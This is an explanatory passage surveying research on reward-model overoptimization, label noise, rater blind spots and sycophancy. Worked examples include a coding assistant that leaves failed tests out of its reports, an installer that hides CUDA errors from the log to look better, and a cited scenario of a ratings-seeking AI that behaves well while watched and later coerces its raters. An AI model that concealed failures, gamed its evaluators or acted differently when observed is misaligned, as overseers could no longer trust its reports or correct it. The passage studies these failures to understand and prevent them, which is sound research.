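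Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. They also trained five reward models on the same labels, with different random starting points. Under best-of-n sampling, using the average of the five scores prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean but not when they were noisy, probably because all five models had learned from the same flipped labels. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented it even with noisy labels, so the models must have disagreed about at least some of the overrated outputs.

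Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most recent measurement in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward reached as the number of responses increased.

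This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. That is extremely slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Their theory suggests why. In a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

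√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it.

Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which they drew once and then held fixed. About a third of the labels differed from the clean ones. Many of these were probably close calls, since a label was more likely to flip when the two responses had similar true scores. The trend was the same but the fit was looser, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out.

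Ordinary accuracy tests can understate the harm from label noise. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25% of their labels with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, while training pushes a policy toward whichever responses the reward model overrates most.

### More labels and new reward models

Frozen noise shrinks as developers collect more labels. With 2,000 comparisons instead of 20, the irrelevant phrase from the earlier example would usually win between 48% and 52% of the time and have an accidental lead of less than 0.1 points.

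Collecting the new labels on the policy's latest outputs helps, because the reward model's errors do the most damage there. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds with small models, again treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward eventually collapsed to below its starting level. By the fourth, it stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from the starting model, and the predicted and true rewards were much closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

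Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Gao and colleagues had predicted that retraining would delay the decline in true reward without reducing the share of selection wasted on noise. They assumed that each new reward model would be as noisy as the last. That is reasonable if each model is trained only on its own round of labels, but pooling gives each new model more data than the one before. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting the policy from the original model each round worked better, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover.

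Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove an error that the raters share. Reviewers who never open the test log will prefer a smooth report that leaves out the failed tests to one that includes them. The reward model learns this preference roughly from 20 comparisons and precisely from 2,000. Retraining it on the policy's latest outputs doesn't help either. If the policy has started to write more reports with faults that show only in the log, the reviewers will approve those too, and the new reward model will learn from more examples of the same mistake.

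The experiments that use a reward model in place of human evaluators can't measure this problem, because they define that model's judgments as correct. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between people's labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization, and their study leaves it out.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, studied a case between the two. They flipped labels at random, but more often for some kinds of output than others. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 on HarmBench, a safety test, after training with a reward model that was fitted to these labels without correction. It scored 0.794 with their correction method, which used a small set of clean labels to estimate where the flips were. The method needed the clean labels because noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate error rates that vary from output to output.

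A developer can partly tell the two problems apart by training a second reward model on new comparisons from the same raters. If an output scored high because of random errors in the first set of labels, it should lose most of its lead under the second model. If it keeps the lead, the output may be good, the raters may be missing the same flaw, or both reward models may have a weakness that comes from the language model they started from. For the coding assistant, someone would have to open the test log to find out.

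## Why errors that follow what raters cannot check favor appearing correct

More labels and newer reward models do not remove a blind spot that all the raters share. Like natural selection, training makes outputs that earn above-average reward more common, including those that earn it only because no rater checked the part that was wrong.

### How selection acts on a trait

Evolutionary game theory has a standard description of this process, called replicator dynamics. In the form that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) give in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, it becomes a rule for a policy's outputs:

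rate of change of an output's share = share × (its reward − average reward)

An output's share is its probability under the policy. Now give each output a number for some trait. The trait could be the length of a report, or it could be 1 if the report mentions a failed test and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying both sides by that number and adding up over all outputs gives

rate of change of the trait's average = covariance of the trait with the given reward

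Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to get higher rewards, and negative if they tend to get lower ones.

Biologists know this rule as part of the Price equation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms. Frank's version of the rule is true by definition because it uses the amount each type actually grew. Replacing growth with reward assumes that an output's share depends only on its own reward and the average. Neural networks violate this assumption to some extent, since rewarding one report also makes similar reports more likely.

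The given reward is the true reward plus the bias b plus noise, so the covariance splits up too:

covariance with given reward = covariance with true reward + covariance with b

The noise averages to zero, so it drops out. With random flips, b depends only on correctness, and the two terms add up to J times the covariance with true reward. If J is positive, every trait moves in the same direction as under perfect scoring, but more slowly.

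When raters cannot see certain faults, the reward error b covaries with whatever traits the outputs with those faults share, such as looking finished. If that covariance is large enough, training makes such a trait more common even though outputs with it tend to have lower true reward.

### Two reviewers after five updates

The misclicking and log-skipping reviewers each made errors on 10% of the coding assistant's reports. The table shows how the mix of those reports changes over five updates. Each update multiplies a report's share by exp(reward), which is about 2.7 for a reward of 1, then rescales the shares to total 100%. "Plausibly wrong" reports have a fault that shows only in the test log.

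| Kind of report | True reward | Share at start | Misclicking reviewer's average reward | Share after 5 updates | Log-skipping reviewer's average reward | Share after 5 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 99.2% | 1 | 87.4% |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.2% |
| Plausibly wrong | 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3% | 1 | 12.5% |

The covariance rule gives whether plausibly wrong reports initially become more or less common. Under perfect scoring, being plausibly wrong would have a covariance of −0.07 with the reward. The misclicking reviewer shrinks this to −0.056. The log-skipping reviewer's bias instead adds 0.09 to the original −0.07, for a total of +0.02, so plausibly wrong reports initially become more common.

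Training with the reviewer who skipped the log still reduced broken fixes from 30% of reports to under 13%. But the share of broken fixes with faults that show only in the log rose from a third to nearly all. If the same reviewer audited the trained assistant, they would find a fault in about one report in 600.

### When plausible errors overtake correct work

The reviewer who skips the logs gives correct and plausibly wrong reports the same reward, so their ratio stays at seven to one, and plausibly wrong reports never exceed 12.5% of all reports, however long training lasts. A reviewer's inability to detect certain errors, by itself, only prevents training from removing them. Wrong outputs have to earn more reward than correct ones to displace them.

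This can happen if correct work sometimes looks worse than incorrect work. Suppose the reviewer also rejects a tenth of the working fixes because their reports mention a limitation or an untidy workaround. A report that leaves out a failed test gives the reviewer no such reason to reject it.

| Kind of report | True reward | Given reward | Start | 3 updates | 10 updates | 20 updates | 50 updates |
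| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 0.9 | 70% | 82.5% | 72.0% | 48.6% | 4.5% |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 0 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plausibly wrong | 0 | 1 | 10% | 15.9% | 28.0% | 51.4% | 95.5% |
| Average given reward | | | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The share of correct reports rises while there are visibly wrong ones to replace, then falls, and the average given reward rises throughout. This is the same pattern of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but here it needs no reward model and no sampling noise. It does need time. A gap of 0.1 takes about 20 updates to bring the two kinds level, while most of the real improvement came in the first three. (The table also assumes that a failed attempt to hide a fault costs no more than an open failure.)

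Plausible errors can also dominate because correct outputs start out rare. On a hard task, the assistant's reports might start out 5% correct, 85% visibly wrong and 10% plausibly wrong. Rewards from the reviewer who skips the logs then shift the mix to 33% correct and 67% plausibly wrong. Accuracy has risen more than sixfold, but two-thirds of the reports now contain errors the reviewer can't see. Reports that openly admit failure have disappeared because they receive no reward.

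Common training methods don't follow replicator dynamics exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent comes close, and that natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities, matches them exactly. Hennes and colleagues show that the ordinary method multiplies each output's update by its current probability, which gives common outputs an extra advantage.

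This matters most when rewards are tied. In the GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, the most common of several equally rewarded ways of answering eventually displaces the others. If each kind of report counts as one way of answering, the log-skipping reviewer would produce an assistant that is always correct on the easy task, where correct reports start out more common, and always wrong on the hard task. The replicator numbers therefore understate how often the trained policy is correct on tasks it could already do, and overstate it on tasks it mostly couldn't.

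### A measured case

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of the covariance rule for training with a KL penalty. For the policy that best trades off reward against the penalty, the change in how often a behavior occurs is

covariance(behavior, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's outputs, and β is 1 divided by the penalty weight. When β is small, this is close to β times the plain covariance. When β is large, the exponential gives the very highest scores most of the weight. A behavior that lowers the reward on average can then still spread, if a few of the outputs that show it score extremely well.

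They applied this to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and either added a false hint from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

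Best-of-n sampling then made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This partly follows, or nearly follows, from the setup, because the same kind of score both defined the two groups and selected the responses. The result is still informative, since the scores used to define the groups came from a different model's responses. It also shows that optimization doesn't always favor the flattering answer, because the reward models scored the correction higher on most questions.

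In theory, raters' bias also has to be strong enough to make the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one positive before a standard reward model favors agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings and 1% of the time in the tenth. They prefer agreement in most pairings, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favors correction. A blind spot is more dangerous than a mild preference because raters never strongly reject a fault they cannot see, so there are no such cases to offset the bias.

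### Earlier forms of the argument

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Stronger pay incentives for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, but only if the tasks compete for the worker's time. In that case, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no performance pay, provided the worker will still do a reasonable amount of every task.

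In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that optimizes an incomplete objective. People care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them, and improving one attribute uses up resources that others need. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that, under further conditions, the true value to people eventually falls below any given level.

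The result depends heavily on those conditions. Gains in one attribute must eventually stop making up for losses in another, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the system must fully optimize a fixed objective. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each. If the other two attributes can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1, so the loss is real but limited.

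An attribute that raters ignore declines only if it covaries negatively with reward, meaning that outputs with less of it tend to earn more. Thorough testing makes the coding assistant's report less smooth because it turns up failures that the assistant then has to report.

The argument took a different form in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center. They imagined training an AI to answer questions about what it knows, with human answers as the training signal. One possible result is a model that reports what it knows. Another is a "human simulator", which works out what a person looking at the same evidence would believe and says that. The two give identical answers wherever people are right. Where people are wrong, the human simulator matches the training answers better. All the selection between the two therefore comes from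 questions that people answered wrongly, and if the training data contain none, something else has to decide, such as which model is easier to learn. (Lang and colleagues later developed a theory of raters who see only part of what happens.)

In item 20 of the list in his 2022 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that a system learns its raters' errors along with their ratings. He also draws a much stronger conclusion there, that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people who gave them. The covariance rule is far from enough to support that conclusion, because it covers only how common an output becomes.

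Bowkis and colleagues give the most modest version, in an argument about using AI agents to do alignment research. They discuss "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. If human approval shapes the agents' research, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the kind that human reviewers miss. This can happen even if the agents have no hidden aim.

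The first table shows the same concentration. Unseen errors went from a third of all errors to nearly all of them, but the total fell by more than half, so a larger share of unseen errors does not imply more errors overall. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could end up containing more errors than comparable human research, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch.

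This worry depends on what happens after review. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon it. But a mistaken safety assessment of a very capable AI system could lead a developer to release it before anyone discovers the error.

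### The objection from mislabeled data

Neural networks can learn well from data whose labels are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. The best network still classified more than 90% of new digits correctly. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

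Networks can also learn from labels whose errors are unevenly spread. In another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, the researchers made some wrong labels more common than others, including those that networks most easily confuse with the right answer. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the correct one. If networks can learn despite biased labels like these, biased human ratings might reduce performance slightly and do no other harm.

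The usual reply is that the correct label was still the most common one for every kind of digit, except at the extreme setting where accuracy fell. This corresponds to a small but positive J everywhere, and the covariance argument predicts learning in that case too. Rolnick and colleagues let the errors depend on the correct digit but not on the particular image. A blind spot is more like annotators labeling every seven with a crossbar as a one. The network then gets only the wrong label for those images, and more data will not correct the error.

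Another reply is that the experiments scored only the network's top answer, which can hide errors it has learned. Suppose annotators label a fifth of all ones as sevens. A network that learned this perfectly would give "seven" a 20% probability on each image of a one, but its top answer would always be "one". A policy that samples its outputs would sometimes answer "seven". This can't be the whole explanation, though, because noise also increases the amount of data needed for learning, even when the right label remains the most common. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy with 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

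Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models often did better than their weaker teachers, and larger ones copied fewer of the teachers' mistakes. But when the mistakes were easy to predict, the strong models copied many of them. Yudkowsky's item is about predictable errors like these.

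The most important difference is that a policy produces the outputs that the evaluator scores, while a classifier doesn't choose its images. If 1% of the digits are sevens with crossbars, getting them wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point both before and after training. Training a policy can increase the share of its outputs that the evaluator can't check.

How much the share of plausibly wrong reports grows depends on the reward gap between them and correct reports. Suppose 79% of reports are correct, 20% are visibly wrong and 1% are plausibly wrong. If correct and plausibly wrong reports earn the same reward, the plausibly wrong share never rises above 1.25%, and the harm is small, as the objection holds. If plausibly wrong reports earn 0.1 more, they overtake the correct ones after about 44 updates like those in the tables. The objection is therefore correct when the policy is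 already mostly correct and correct outputs look at least as good as undetected errors, but not on hard tasks or where honesty makes good work look worse.

In the written dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre and Wentworth (2023) disagree about whether small errors matter. Wentworth argues that a slightly inaccurate reward is harmless if it is roughly accurate everywhere, and that human ratings are dangerous because they are wildly wrong in some situations. Tyre responds by describing how, at 20, trying to maximize the number of pages read per day led to choosing light, quick books. The measure slightly overvalued easy books and was not wildly wrong anywhere, but there were plenty of easy books to choose from.

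Both points fit the covariance rule. If the given reward is never off by more than a small amount, a policy that maximizes it loses at most twice that amount of true reward. Selection can still change behavior completely within that limit, as it did with the page count. Pages per day was also a poor approximation of what Tyre wanted from reading, and Wentworth's condition would exclude it.

### Maximizing the verdict or repeating what earned it

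So far, the argument assumes only that rewarded outputs become more common. Wentworth also expects training to produce a system that aims at high ratings. When high ratings conflict with the intended goal during training, a system that pursues ratings gets more reward than one that pursues the goal, so training favors pursuing ratings. Once deployed with more power, the system could raise its ratings in ways it never used in training. In one of Wentworth's examples, the system locks raters into suits that force their fingers onto the approval button.

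Tyre objects that training would penalize anything resembling that, and that a system probably learns simple aversions, such as not harming people, long before it has a detailed model of the rating process. Wentworth replies that a system aiming at ratings would behave well in a simulated test because the real raters are watching, but would behave differently once it could control them. Good behavior in training is consistent with both accounts, so it can't show which is right. Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's item describes what happens if a system maximizes human ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system.

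Alex Turner disputes that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward changes the policy's parameters, strengthening whatever computations produced the rewarded output. The policy doesn't need to represent reward or want it for this to happen. It also means that training can reinforce only what the policy does. A reviewer might approve any report that came with a bribe, but if the policy never offers one, this weakness has no effect on training.

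The mathematics supports Turner on this point. In Rad and colleagues' model, an output with zero probability stays at zero. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in a yes-or-no behavior is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is how often the starting policy shows it. The initial shift is therefore about 900 times smaller for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 outputs than for one that occurs once in ten, given the same rewards.

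Language models give almost every output a nonzero probability, but a rare output matters only if it turns up during training. If a run samples ten million outputs, a trick with a one-in-a-billion chance per output will probably never appear. One with a chance of one in 10,000 will appear about 1,000 times, even if training never makes it more common.

A policy can also reach new outputs by small steps. Tyre describes how this could happen without any plan. A policy first misrepresents something by accident. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training gradually shapes the accidents into more sophisticated deception. Networks also generalize, so rewarding reports that leave out one failed test could make reports that leave out ten more likely. Outputs that the starting policy would never have written may become common later, and a blind spot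 that was harmless early in training may then cause harm.

Turner's account doesn't exclude Wentworth's outcome either. If a policy sometimes works out what the reviewer will check, and the resulting reports get more reward, training will reinforce that habit. The accounts differ mainly in how likely this is compared with learning a collection of narrower habits.

An assistant that has only learned to write smooth reports and one that aims at approval can behave differently when the evaluator changes. Suppose a new reviewer reads every test log but never checks whether the assistant weakened the tests. The first assistant will keep leaving out the failures, and the reviewer will reject those reports. The second, if it can tell what the reviewer checks, will start to weaken the tests before it has ever earned a reward for doing so.

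## Deceptive inflation and overjustification when raters see only part

The replicator tables follow a policy through a limited number of updates. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF produces with unlimited data and training when the only flaw is that raters see just part of what happened. ChatGPT users are in this position when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. If the resulting policy is worse than the best one, then raters overestimate its work more than the best policy's, or they underestimate it less because the policy gives up real value to look better, or both.

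### States, observations and beliefs

The theory treats a task as a sequence of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the parts nobody looks at. The policy's actions change the state, and each state has a reward. The sum of the rewards along a sequence is its return, which is used here in place of the true reward from the earlier sections. A policy's true value is its average return over the sequences it produces.

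The policy sees the states themselves. The rater sees only an observation of each one, such as the lines in a log file, and different states can produce the same observation. From the observations, the rater forms a belief, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have happened. The rater then judges the work by its expected return under this belief:

apparent return = sum of (believed probability × return) over all possible sequences

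Suppose a log is consistent with two sequences, one worth 1 point and the other −5, and the rater considers them equally likely. The apparent return is then −2, whichever sequence happened. The rater's belief can come from careful reasoning or a bad guess, since the main theorem puts no condition on it.

The chance that raters prefer one piece of work to another depends on the difference in apparent return, through the same formula that RLHF uses to turn comparisons into scores.

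### Why RLHF learns how the work looks

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the exact probability that the rater prefers one sequence to another. From that probability, it can calculate how much more reward the rater thinks one sequence earned than the other. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it treats this as the difference in reward between what actually happened in the two sequences, although the rater was judging what seemed to have happened.

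If we fix one sequence as a reference, these leads determine the score of every other sequence, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. These scores are the apparent returns, so RLHF favors the policy with the highest average apparent return, or apparent value for short.

This derivation assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning the same state always looks the same. If observations are partly random, the recorded preferences average over whatever the rater happened to see, and inverting the formula no longer gives the average apparent return. The derivation also assumes that the reward model can give any score to any sequence. The argument also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

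### Overestimation and underestimation

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. At most one of them is above zero for any sequence, so

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

The same equation holds for a policy's averages. If every verdict and every true reward is 0 or 1, the average overestimation error is the share of all outputs that are false positives, and the average underestimation error is the share that are false negatives.

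Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference.

Neither definition mentions intent. The term "deceptive" follows a philosophical account of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet that description without representing anyone's beliefs.

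Reducing a rater's underestimate is normally good because it leaves the rater better informed. It becomes overjustification when it comes with a loss of real value. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to explain last week's work, but the student spends the full hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

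### The theorem and its proof

The best policy is the one with the highest true value, and the selected policy is the one with the highest apparent value. If the selected policy does not also have the highest true value, and the best policy does not also have the highest apparent value, then the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best policy.

The proof starts from the fact that the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. By the equation above, its overestimation error minus its underestimation error is also larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error, together with the higher apparent value, is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error, together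 with the lower true value, is overjustification.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify this result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The rater's error must favor the selected policy over the best one by at least the difference in their true values. For example, a policy that is 3 points worse than the best one can be selected only if the rater's error favors it over the best one by at least 3 points.

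The proof does not depend on the rater's belief, so it applies to any evaluator whose scores differ from the true reward. The earlier reviewer, for example, skips the test log and also rejects a tenth of the working fixes. An assistant that always writes correct reports has a true value of 1 and an apparent value of 0.9. One that writes only plausibly wrong reports has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 1. Compared with the first assistant, the second raises overestimation from 0 to 1 and lowers underestimation from 0.1 to 0, so it shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The theorem does not apply to random flips with a positive Youden's J, because the policy with the highest true value then also has the highest apparent value.

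The assumption about the best policy excludes ties. For the reviewer who only skips the log, correct and plausibly wrong reports both earn 1. A policy that writes only plausibly wrong reports is then as good as any by apparent value, but so is the best policy. Overestimation goes up while apparent value stays the same, so neither definition fits, although every fix is broken. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem without this assumption, and a tie like this one is a counterexample to that version.)

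So the theorem does little more than classify failures when they occur. Whether a failure occurs depends on the task and on what the rater believes.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the main worked example, an assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages, so that successes still appear in the log but failures don't. A hidden failure loses a further r points because users dislike it.

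If the log stops after the drivers, either the assistant never tried to install CUDA, or it tried, failed and hid the error. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and suspicion is 50%. If the assistant logs openly, half the attempts end at 11 points and half at −4, for an average of 3.5. The rater sees everything relevant, so the apparent value is also 3.5. If the assistant hides errors, half the attempts end at 11 and half at −5, for a true value of 3. But the rater doesn't know that a silent log means failure, so they assign a 50% chance to a harmless stop worth 1 and a 50% chance to a hidden failure worth −5, for an apparent return of −2. The apparent value of hiding errors is the average of 11 and −2, which is 4.5.

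The table adds the option of stopping after the drivers, and a second case with a harder installation and a more suspicious rater.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

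In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation because the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for open logging.

The two ways of installing CUDA look the same when the installation succeeds, so the choice depends only on how failures look. An open failure is worth −4. A silent log has an apparent return of 1 − suspicion × (5 + r). Hiding looks better whenever

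1 − suspicion × (5 + r) > −4, or suspicion < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, RLHF favors open logging only if the rater is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If users don't mind hiding in itself, r is zero, and hiding looks better unless the rater is certain that a silent log conceals a failure. If r is 45, a suspicion of just over 10% makes open logging look better. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success, although that chance affects how often there is a failure to hide.

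### When suspicion backfires

Hiring more suspicious raters can lead to overjustification. In the second case, the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, which is above the threshold. CUDA now installs only one time in ten, and the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater scores at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the policy that tries to install CUDA and logs everything, which has a true value of −2.5. The attempt will probably fail, but it lets the rater see that the assistant has hidden nothing.

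Less suspicion doesn't help either, because at 10% suspicion RLHF goes back to hiding errors, for a true value of −3.4. Stopping is the best policy whenever the success chance is below one in three, but no level of suspicion leads RLHF to stop if there is any chance of success. A hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better log if it succeeds, so it always looks better than stopping.

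In a second example from Lang and colleagues, silence can be a sign of success. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing and a failed one prints an error. A "verbose" option prints a long report on success, which annoys the user and subtracts 1 point. With a 50% chance of success, the default installation adds 2 points on average, the verbose one adds 1.5, and skipping NumPy adds nothing.

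The rater's view of these options depends on trust, the probability the rater gives to a successful installation when the log shows nothing about it. At 90% trust, an assistant that skips installing NumPy appears to add 4.5 points for doing nothing, and RLHF selects that policy. At 10% trust, the rater gives little credit for an empty log, and RLHF selects the verbose installation. RLHF switches between the two policies at 30% trust. The default installation is the best choice, but it doesn't look best to the rater at any level of trust.

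Skipping NumPy at 90% trust meets both definitions. It inflates the rater's estimate, and it also removes the small underestimate (0.25 points) that comes with a successful silent installation. So a policy can meet the formal definition of overjustification without showing the rater anything, although the name fits the verbose installation much better.

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds with a simulated rater. The trained policy switched behavior exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. The exceptions probably arose because the reward model gave each state a fixed score and added the scores up. In the NumPy example, a failed installation looks 1 point worse than stopping if Python is missing, but more than 1 point worse if Python is installed, because stopping then earns credit for a possible silent success. No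 fixed score for a failure can reproduce both differences.

### Raters who know the policy

The errors disappear on average if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly. Suppose the rater knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors. If the log shows nothing after the driver installation, the rater can then be certain that the CUDA installation failed, and the apparent return is −5. The apparent value of hiding errors falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy the rater knows, however little the rater sees. A rater who knew the policy and the task perfectly could estimate the policy's average return without looking at any work.

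However, the rater's belief has to match the policy under evaluation, and training changes the policy. Suppose the starting assistant stops after the drivers half the time, logs openly 40% of the time and hides errors 10% of the time, with a 50% success chance. Out of 100 attempts, 50 leave a silent log because the assistant stopped and 5 because it hid a failure. A perfectly informed rater's suspicion is 5 in 55, or about 9%, far below the threshold. A reward model fitted to this rater's choices will favor hiding errors, even though the rater made no mistake. If the developer collects new comparisons after the policy shifts, and the rater knows about the shift, the same silent logs will score badly.

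Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, work out what a person would need to know to stay calibrated as an assistant's policy changes, meaning that events the person considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It is enough to know how the environment works, the assistant's initial policy and the rule that updates it. Well-calibrated uncertainty about the initial policy can replace exact knowledge of it. Either condition is unrealistic for people rating a large language model, but raters would at least become better calibrated if they regularly learned what was missing from earlier silent logs.

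### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it uses a false model of the rater. Lang and colleagues ask what a learning method could infer if it knew exactly what the rater believes after every possible observation. The method could then treat a preference as information about the events the rater imagines instead of the real ones. If the rater approves a silent log because they think the assistant sensibly stopped, the method learns that stopping is good and can still score hidden failures separately.

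This doesn't always recover the true returns. The beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence, and the returns form a vector G. Unlimited comparisons reveal B·G, up to a constant. Any change to G that B maps to zero leaves every comparison the same, so feedback can't detect it. Returns must be sums of rewards for individual states, which rules out some of these changes. Any that remain are the ambiguity in the returns. If none remain, feedback determines the returns completely.

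In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. Suppose the rater thinks 90% of successes came from open logging. Raising the reward for success with hidden errors by 9 points and lowering the reward for success with open logging by 1 point changes the rater's expected return by 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the new rewards fit the feedback exactly as well as the true ones. But under the new rewards, hiding errors has an average return of 7.5 and logging openly only 3 (with 50% success and r at 1). A method that settled on these rewards would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

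The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though skipping NumPy and silently installing it produce the same log. Rewards are assigned to states, and comparisons of other logs determine enough of those rewards to distinguish the two.

To test the idea, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that has access to the rater's beliefs. They gave both versions the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities, then computed the best policy for each learned reward.

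| Example | Success chance | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Logs openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs by default | Installs by default |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs by default | Installs by default |

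Knowing the beliefs fixed three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first row to the ambiguity. They consider the success in the second row luck, since it has the same ambiguity, so the theory guarantees the improvement only in the NumPy rows. The problems are also tiny, with a handful of states and no language model or human rater, so the experiment shows little more than that the method can work in principle.

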